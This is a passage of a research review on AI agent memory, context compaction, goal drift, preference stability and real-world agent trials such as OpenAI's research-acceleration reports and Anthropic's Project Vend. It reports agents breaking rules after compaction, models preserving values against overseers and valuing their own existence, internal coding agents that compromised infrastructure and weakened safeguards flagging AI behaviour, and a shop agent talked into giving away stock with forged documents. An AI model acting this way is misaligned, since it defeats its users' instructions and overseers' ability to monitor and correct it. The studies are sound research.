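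GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.23% with Hooks and 44.34% with Foresight on 173 tasks in simulated personal apps. The best of six other memory systems scored 36.53% and took longer. With Mem0, the agent passed 35.8% of early checkpoints but 23.6% of late ones, while its score with Hooks fell by only 0.7 points. In one task, the agent had to react to a notice it had posted earlier. Mem0 had stored the notice but failed to retrieve the reference the agent needed to find it.

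When the researchers added extra retrieval to Mem0 at the points where the agent needed personal information, its score rose from 29.49% to 35.29%, but it took 82% longer. The timing of retrieval therefore seems to matter, as well as what the system stores.

A harder test, MemoryArena, consists of sequences of tasks in which later tasks depend on earlier ones. With Foresight, a fairly small model completed 48.33% of the mathematics and physics sequences, compared with 36.67% for the next-best system. It completed only 4.81% of the travel-planning sequences.

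### What compaction loses

An agent can keep making progress after compaction while forgetting how its user wanted the work done. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of compaction on long programming and research tasks, and varied the point at which compaction happened from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its context many times per run at 160,000 tokens. Early compaction hurt the older GPT-5.3-Codex more. On a test of reproducing research papers, it scored about 60% when compaction happened at 260,000 tokens or later, but 38% at 160,000.

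No method clearly beat an ordinary summary written by the model. Salle and colleagues think summaries work well on these tests because the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, where the agent can look up code it has forgotten.

Once a summary replaces the conversation, an agent can't recover a rule that appeared only in the conversation if the summary leaves it out. In one test, agents had to recreate an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely came back. Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

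The researchers found a similar pattern in 269 instructions from 44 real programming sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, 81% survived, compared with about 17% in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which Salle and colleagues cite. That paper used artificial constraints, such as not deleting emails without confirmation, and mostly tested models with smaller context windows.

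An agent that loses a rule won't necessarily break it. In the program-copying test, cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it started. Chen (2026) tested the effect directly in *Governance Decay* by giving agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of other work, and finally a request that would break the rule.

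Seven models broke the rule in 0% of runs while it was still in the context and in 30% after compaction. Chen checked the summaries in a smaller set of runs, where the models broke the rule 0% of the time when the summary had kept it and 38% when it hadn't. Chen also edited summaries for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule and in none when Chen put it back, which is strong evidence that the omission was the cause.

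These scenarios used very short summaries and always ended with a forbidden request, so agents in ordinary use should break rules less often. Copying the rule into the context after every compaction took only about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. The problem didn't affect rules in the system message, which scaffolds usually leave out of compaction. But someone has to recognize that a rule needs protecting, and users often give important instructions in passing.

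### Changing the weights in use

Continual learning would store experience in the model's weights. The main obstacle is that a network doesn't keep each fact or skill in a separate place, so training on new material also changes weights that old skills depend on. The resulting damage to those skills is called catastrophic forgetting.

The other obstacle is a shortage of examples. Pretraining shows a model the same fact in many wordings, but a user may mention a rule only once. Training on that one sentence can teach the model to repeat the rule but not to apply it.

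In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT addressed the shortage of examples with a system called SEAL. A model read a passage, wrote study notes about it and trained on them. It then answered questions without seeing the passage. It answered about 33% of the questions correctly before training and 34% after training on the passage alone. After reinforcement learning had taught it to write more useful notes, it reached 47%. But as it learned more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

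The same year, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tried to reduce forgetting by using a network with a large table of memory slots and changing only the slots most specific to the new facts. Learning those facts with ordinary fine-tuning cut the model's score on a test of existing knowledge by 89%, while their method cut it by 11%. However, the method requires a memory layer that standard transformers don't have. If continual learning turns out to need such changes to the architecture, the stronger form of the doubt would be partly right.

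Some 2026 work trains models to handle notes better. According to Salle and colleagues, the company Cursor includes compaction in the reinforcement learning of its programming model. Wu and colleagues trained an open model to write reminders for another agent. Before training, the reminders made that agent slightly worse; afterwards, they raised its score on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%. In both cases the weights change before the model is deployed, so anything it learns during use still has to go into its notes.

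### Can notes replace learning on the job?

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, published an essay that clearly states the case against notes (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models to help produce the podcast. He concluded that large companies weren't being too cautious about AI, and that it was hard to get humanlike work out of models because they lacked some fundamental abilities, most importantly the ability to learn from practice.

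Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by letting each pupil try once, sending them away after a mistake, and giving the next pupil written instructions. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. He thought summaries might work fairly well in programming, where so much is already text, but would lose too much in other jobs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less sceptical about many of these points in his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*.

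Patel developed the argument in a December 2025 essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were spending heavily to train particular skills into models before release, and Patel argued that this would be pointless if a system that learned like a person were close.

Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) argue for using notes as memory in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*. Their agent spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning, with a person checking in once a day. It went through 47 context resets and resumed from its files each time. Its weights never changed, but its notes affected its later work. When a worker agent stopped before the job it was watching had finished, the main agent added a rule to every worker's instructions. After a worker stopped early again, a check was added to the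 scaffold to prevent it, and the mistake didn't recur.

This was a single run of a system the researchers designed themselves, and they call it an existence proof. It shows that an agent can use notes to continue a project through many resets, but not that the agent became a better researcher. Nijkamp and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes updating weights should have to show that doing so works better than this kind of record-keeping.

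A new employee's first month shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose Maya joins a shop's refunds department and handles 400 claims that month. On her first day, her manager tells her never to refund a trade customer without asking. She soon learns that the courier's tracking page runs a day late. By the end of the month, she can often sense that a claim is false before she can explain why. An agent doing the same job at 10,000 tokens per claim would use 4 million tokens, four times the largest current context windows.

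| What Maya learns | Long context window | Stored notes | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule about trade customers | Lost after about 100 claims, or one week | Kept exactly, if compaction doesn't drop it | Hard to learn reliably from one mention |
| The delay on the tracking page | Kept only while recent examples remain | Kept, if the agent looks it up when it matters | Learnable from repeated cases, but hard to correct if the courier fixes the page |
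| A sense for false claims | Based on the latest 100 claims | Old claims are searchable, but a written description may miss the pattern | Probably the best fit, at the risk of damaging other skills |

Notes are clearly better for the rule, and an agent with a complete log would recall old claims more precisely than Maya does. Patel's argument is strongest for the last row. Even there, an agent with a PRO-LONG log could search all 400 claims for patterns or write a program to score new ones, so it isn't obvious that it needs new weights.

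How much this matters also depends on the job. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work that ends on delivery from responsibilities that stay open as circumstances change. Notes that last for one project may be enough for work that ends on delivery, but Maya's job is an ongoing responsibility.

A direct test would be to give two copies of the same model the same month of work. Both would keep a complete log and the best available notes, but only one would also update its weights. In the second month, both would handle new cases alongside people who had done the same training. If the copy with fixed weights stopped improving while the other copy and the people kept getting better, Patel would be right. If it improved as much as they did, changing the weights would be unnecessary for that job. The test should include work outside programming and check whether the updated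 model had lost any old skills.

METR's software jobs would make a useful test, since the people who maintained the code did them much faster than contractors. If an agent closed most of that gap after a month of taking notes, that would be strong evidence against Patel's view. PRO-LONG's NetHack experiment is a small version of such a test. GPT-5.6's best score was still rising in the fifth game, but five games in one dungeon are too few to show when notes stop helping.

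## Experiments on goals

Notes can keep a goal available to an agent for weeks, but the agent may still stop acting on it. The early doubt about lasting goals also combined three questions that need different experiments:

- Does an agent keep to a goal that somebody gave it?
- Does a model have stable preferences, so that it favours the same outcomes in different contexts?
- Does a model form long-term goals that nobody gave it?

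### Goal drift in simulated trading

Measuring goal drift requires a setting in which an agent's actions show which goal it is following. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated stock trading, in which the agent manages a fictional firm's investments. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the agent's context, gives it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The available stocks form two groups, one good for profits and one good for low emissions, so the agent can't use the same money to pursue both goals.

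At each step, which represents three months, the agent receives new prices and buys or sells stocks. It also receives messages that favour the competing goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read that rival firms are making more money, or get an email from an unhappy investor. Once it starts to drift from its goal, it sees news articles praising its strategy. None of the messages contains a direct instruction to change goals.

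The drift score compares this run with a baseline run that has no such messages. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks in the baseline but only 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1. A separate score covers stocks that the agent should have sold but kept.

The four models, all from 2024, drifted a lot when the prompt only stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's one and only goal. The most effective messages appealed to values that developers train into models, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds.

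In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profits as a means to its emissions goal, then switch back to that goal once the fund met a set condition, such as reaching a certain size. Drift grew as the record of earlier steps got longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly after the switch, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest runs it kept a few stocks it should have sold.

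The number of tokens was probably not the main cause of the drift, because drift fell on almost every measure when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking record with filler of the same length. They then replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text. More of this text led to more drift, apparently because the agents continued the pattern of meaningless replies. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. But we would expect networks that first learned to continue text to continue such patterns, and this would explain why switching goals was harder than sticking to one.

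### Newer agents and longer runs

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models from 2025. Under the same kind of pressure, the newer models hardly drifted from the profit goal over 30 steps.

The models were less reliable when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. After GPT-4o mini had traded for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued its drift. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the longest goal-switching test, only GPT-5.1 did so within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

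Some of this drift may be misunderstanding, since GPT-5-mini became consistent only when the prompt explicitly required it to reinvest existing holdings as well as new money. Inherited drift could still matter in practice, because agents often continue from a record that another agent wrote.

An agent can also abandon an instruction because it conflicts with values from training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and 12 requests in a row. In one experiment, the rule put speed ahead of an extra security check, while the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. It didn't drift in the same way when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

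Training doesn't always protect such values. Another model, Grok Code Fast 1, broke a rule requiring it to anonymize user records when it was under pressure from comments about data quality. The experiments covered only three models and three pairs of values, with ten runs of each, so they show that such drift happens but not how common it is.

These tests last a few dozen steps at most. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents work for much longer, building browser games from scratch. A typical build took about a thousand model calls, with several rounds of compaction, and about three to seven hours at a standard output speed. The researchers sampled actions from each quarter of a run and had a language model judge whether each action still served the task.

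By that measure, GPT-6 Astra stayed on its goal 100% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 99.7% and Kimi K3 96.1%. None of them got worse towards the end. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely in the last quarter (91.4% of sampled actions, down from 100%), but nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal, and much of it had been approved later. Most of Kimi K3's lapses broke rules about how to work, for example by starting to write code when asked only for a plan. Similarly, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lose instructions about how to work more often than instructions about what to build.

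The results are good evidence that current agents can keep to a written goal through hours of ordinary work, although nobody was trying to push these agents off their task and the judge was a language model. Staying on the goal was not enough for them to succeed, and even the best agent scored under two thirds on the tests of whether its games worked.

In Nijkamp and colleagues' ten-day project, the agent reread its plan and its user's decisions at every restart, so the model only had to keep to the goal between restarts.

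### Stopping too early and trying too little

An agent can remember its goal and still stop before reaching it. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks that require a set number of results, such as finding 100 different items in a code repository that match a description. A hidden checker counts the valid items. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition when the target was 100.

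Poor record-keeping explains many of these failures, even though they look like a loss of commitment. In a simple scaffold, GPT-5.4 completed 30.6% of 36 tasks. Preventing agents from stopping early didn't make them reach the larger targets reliably, because they kept submitting items they had already found. With a scaffold that also kept track of submitted items and search pages, the model completed 69.4%. The goal was the same in both cases, so much of the problem was memory.

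Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether models make full use of the abilities they have. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so it needs several to get a good estimate. To find out what the model can do, the researchers also have it estimate the height of a single block as a separate task. They then calculate how tall its towers would be if it measured that carefully every time.

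Suppose random choices would give an average tower height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" narrowed the gap somewhat but did not close it. Models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model.

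Models differed in how fully they pursued the same goal, so the claim that they have no goals at all is too simple. But the tests were short, used simple scaffolds and covered models available in early 2025. Developers may also have trained some models to keep their work brief, which would conflict with measuring carefully.

Behaviour alone can also be misleading about a model's goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, move through a maze to a goal square. In one version, the maze contained a key that had no use. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone who saw only those moves might conclude that the model's goal was to collect keys.

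The researchers therefore also trained small programs, called probes, to predict facts about the maze from the model's internal numbers. The probes recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves the model would make next. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This is direct evidence that a model can represent an assigned goal internally and act on it. However, the researchers already knew which goal to look for, and finding an unknown one would be much harder.

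### Do models have stable preferences?

GPT-3 praised science as Sarah and dismissed it as Bob, which suggested that it had no preferences of its own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 later models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

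They then fitted a utility function to the choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome *x* gets a score with an average μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P* = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

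A model can fail this test, despite Ngo's objection that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. If it prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, no set of scores can match its choices. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. More capable models were generally more consistent, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that real value systems emerge as models grow. Developers presumably hadn't intended some of these values, such as valuing an AI's own existence above human well-being.

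Critics found much less stability when they changed how they asked the questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that every model tested gave significantly different answers to survey questions when only the format changed, such as when the answer scale was reversed. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) used several phrasings of the same moral dilemmas and found inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have hidden. According to *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), the values a model expresses in short answers correlate only weakly with those it expresses in long ones.

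Both sets of results can be right. Averaging answers from both orders removes some of the effect of presentation, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. The average could be stable even if individual answers depended heavily on the format. Stability also depends on the type of question. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' answers to a questionnaire about values varied by 9.3% across five wordings, while their decisions in concrete scenarios varied by 2.5%.

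In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when models estimated what another person would want. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers were too inconsistent for one utility function to represent them. This is only indirect evidence about models' own preferences.

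The question of lasting goals depends more on whether these preferences affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. A utility function fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of the rest. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the entries without being told which outcome was at stake.

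| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting text |
|---|---|
| Urging the model to do well | 76.8% |
| Calling it "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offering an outcome it ranked highly instead of one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Attaching a harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The models could do better work, since urging them to do so had a large effect. But the chance to bring about an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference (the 95% interval was 48.7% to 53.6%). I think this is the strongest evidence against treating the fitted utilities as goals. The harmful causes made the work worse, which suggests that values from training can affect a model's effort even when its ranking of other outcomes doesn't.

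### Goals that nobody assigned

In tests, some models have acted to preserve a goal or value against the wishes of the people in charge of them. What this shows depends largely on where the goal came from.

If researchers put the goal in the prompt, the test shows that the model will keep pursuing an instruction even when someone opposes it. That is a safety concern, since ordinary users also write strongly worded goals, but it isn't evidence that the model formed a goal of its own. Researchers can check where the goal came from by removing the sentence that states it. If the behaviour stops, the prompt probably supplied the goal, and if it continues, the goal must have come from training or from something else in the context.

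Arike and colleagues cite a case in which a model tried to protect its values without a prompt telling it to, and they consider it possible that current models have intrinsic goals. This case is better evidence of lasting goals, because the weights are the same at the start of every conversation and a value that training put there doesn't need memory to persist between sessions. GPT-5 mini's preference for security over its instructions is a milder example.

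But developers often train such values into a model deliberately, so they are still assigned in a sense. Protecting a threatened value is also different from having a plan for next year. To show that a model had formed a long-term goal by itself, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same outcome in unrelated tasks and sessions, without any prompt mentioning that outcome. Ideally, the pursuit would also interfere with its assigned work. The experiments described here did not find this, but they are too short to rule it out, and a model hiding a goal might behave normally in all of them.

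### Does finishing long tasks amount to wanting something?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued that the ability to do long tasks is tied to having goals. He wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (So8res, 2023) in response to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had expected agents would admit it. Models at the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and Soares thought that this and their lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

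His argument depends on a behaviourist sense of wanting, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry to load itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

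Long tasks in the real world are full of surprises. To complete them, an AI has to work out what has gone wrong, find a way round it and get back on course, which is the behaviour Soares calls wanting. He therefore thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to succeed at such tasks without showing more of this behaviour. He admitted that the point was vague and seemed almost tautological.

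One reply was that some long tasks don't require this ability. A writer can plant clues throughout a series of books by deciding on the ending, making a note of it and checking the note while writing each chapter.

A more important reply was that the goal might come from the prompt rather than the model. Suppose a model is good at suggesting how to achieve X, even after setbacks, and software carries out its suggestions. The system will pursue X persistently, but it will pursue Y just as persistently if someone changes the prompt. The model is like a short-sighted employee whose manager does the long-term thinking. Critics accepted that such a system might meet Soares's definition, but said that arguments about AI risk depend on a model having the same goal across different situations.

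Soares's defenders answered that a model that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe but would still want things. Soares had claimed that doing long tasks goes together with wanting things, which is a separate question from whether people can see and control what the AI wants.

Later evidence supports Soares, given his behaviourist definition of wanting. Agents that work around errors for hours to finish a game want to finish it in this sense, and such persistence became more common as agents got better at long tasks.

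But the critics seem to be right that people can usually replace an agent's goal. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profits for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profits when they acted without extended reasoning, but Sonnet usually switched when it reasoned first. Their persistence looks more like continuing a pattern than being attached to profits. So far, long tasks have mostly required goals that last for the length of the task and that someone else can change.

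### Philosophical objections to calling them agents

Some philosophers argue that persistent behaviour isn't enough to make something an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set three conditions for autonomous agency, based on theories that tie the mind to a living body:

- **Individuality.** An agent produces and maintains itself through its own activity. A language model's activity doesn't produce the model, or even directly affect it.
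- **Normativity.** An agent generates its own norms or goals. A language model gets them from elsewhere.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** An agent is the source of its interaction with its surroundings and keeps that interaction going. A language model meets this condition only in part.

They describe a language model as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks without having a purpose of its own. Their condition about norms is the closest to the early doubt, and the experiments don't refute it, because a person supplied the goal in nearly all of them. But a coding agent could meet none of their conditions and still finish a month's work, so not meeting them doesn't imply that a system will fail at long tasks.

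Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, make an objection that is easier to test. They argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent during a run, be recognisable as the same agent in separate runs, and not contradict itself. Language models have difficulty meeting these conditions because they keep no record between calls, give varying answers to the same prompt, react strongly to small changes in wording, and interact with the world only through text. Perrier and Bennett think that adding memory and tools doesn't remove these problems, and recommend measuring them before, during and after an agent's deployment.

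The experiments give this view mixed support. In inherited drift, a new model can take over another model's record and continue that model's mistakes as if they were its own. But the agents that built games stayed on their goal for hours, through many separate calls and several summaries.

Perrier and Bennett also accept that a corporation can have an identity without a body, because stable institutions such as the law provide that identity. An agent's files and scaffold could arguably do the same. In that case, the lasting goal would belong to the whole system, and a developer could replace the language model inside it without changing the goal.

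## Records of agents in real use

Benchmark tasks are chosen and written in advance. In ordinary work, the instructions are vaguer, the code or business around the task is larger, and mistakes can cost money. Records of real use cover these conditions, but they also have weaknesses. People choose which jobs to give an agent, and the company that makes the agent often collects and publishes the results.

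### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, which cover the coding agents its own research staff use. *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) explains the original method. An AI agent reviewed sessions, judged whether each task had succeeded, and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. By this method, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

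OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed on 18 November with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated success rates without human help, shown in the top two rows of this table. The bottom two rows give rough estimates of the matching time horizons, calculated by placing each success rate at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's type of curve through both points.

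| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months METR measured. It was also much shorter than METR's, and the October figure is about what METR measured for GPT-5, released 14 months earlier. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but this row is the least reliable because it extrapolates the curve to tasks far shorter than the two-hour ones.

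OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which jobs they gave to agents. If they learned which jobs agents do well and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents. If they delegated harder jobs of the same length, the figures would understate the improvement.

Success also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that required monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that required writing code to run models and serve them to users. Monitoring can last many hours, but each check is probably much like the last. Code for serving models has to fit a large existing system and run fast, so an early mistake can spoil a lot of later work.

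In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, and people still set the research priorities. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. This is some evidence against Byrnes's doubt that a model with fixed weights could contribute new ideas, although it doesn't show how much of the work Codex did.

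A success rate doesn't measure the damage an agent does while working. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. EconoTimes also reports that two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. These incidents are weak evidence that agents form lasting goals of their own, because an agent might do such things as a shortcut to an assigned goal. They better support the claim that an agent can stay on its task and still do something its users would have forbidden.

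### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

Naam compared data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A separate estimate for the best models on 1 September gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, fairly close to the 16 minutes in the table, and about 9 minutes for Google. Naam concluded that the well-known charts are badly misleading about current abilities and future growth.

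Naam's essay takes up three objections, one of which concerns the index he used. He didn't have a METR measurement for every model, so he relied on estimates of METR horizons converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Using these estimates seems to matter for the larger ratios. METR's 27 hours for the best public models is at 50% success, and its 80% horizons have usually been about a fifth as long, which would give a little over five hours at 80%, not 26.7.

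The ratio of 33 is better supported. If it was calculated from the same 12-minute figure for OpenAI, it implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours, which is close to what METR's own results suggest. Even if the ratio were too high by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, it would still be about 14.

Another objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make an experiment work when it is based on a wrong idea, or to fix a problem in a system the agent can't access. METR's tasks have been checked far more carefully. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible at every length, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Correcting the October figures for this would lengthen the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 34, and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 3.5. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible,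 even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap at 80% success, but much less of the gap at 50%.

OpenAI's measure is also strict because it doesn't count a task as a success if a person had to step in. Human researchers ask colleagues questions during a four-hour job without anyone calling the job a failure. OpenAI also hasn't published how often its staff would complete the same tasks alone, and the skilled people METR tested often failed.

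The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The figure can't be converted into a success rate, so it doesn't settle the objection.

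METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is more independent. METR found that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined benchmark tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR had access to internal data and staff interviews, but Anthropic redacted much of the most important evidence (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the public version as showing that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though she had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts.

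There is no second Anthropic that did the same research without agents, so the cause of the acceleration is hard to establish. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Under this model, if computing power for research stayed the same, AI would have to multiply effective research labour by about 3.2 to make progress 1.9 times as fast. If computing power grew in step with labour, both would only have to grow by a factor of 1.9. Tadepalli argues that companies have a strong incentive to give researchers more computing power as they become more productive, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

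I think Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long a job an agent can reliably do at work. But his choice of 80% success makes the difference look especially large. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures. That ratio is within the range METR found between contractors' and maintainers' times on its own code. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume someone who knows the company's systems, much of the gap could come from that knowledge, which an agent has to rebuild or look up for each task. Vague instructions and higher standards probably explain some of the rest.

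### Shops and group projects

OpenAI's figures concern tasks of up to eight human hours. Some public trials have instead left agents with an open-ended goal for weeks.

In the first trial of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs moved the goods. It also had a tool for keeping notes, because the full record would not fit in its context window.

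The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss. When someone pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the agent said it would end its discount codes, but it offered them again within days. It also once claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

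The agent was still running a shop at the end of the month, so it had not forgotten its general goal, but it was poor at turning that goal into decisions, especially when a customer wanted something else. The experiments on goal drift found a similar weakness under pressure. In the shop, the pressure came from real customers who invented their own arguments.

In a second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave the agent better tools for tracking customers and stock. The shop now had few loss-making weeks. Anthropic found that fixed procedures, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped a lot. It also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused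 them. The two agents used the same underlying model, so they may have had the same weakness.

The improvement didn't hold up everywhere. In late 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists tried a version of the shop in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away its stock, partly by showing it forged company documents. It ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures at about the same time, so Project Vend can't show which change made Anthropic's own shop profitable.

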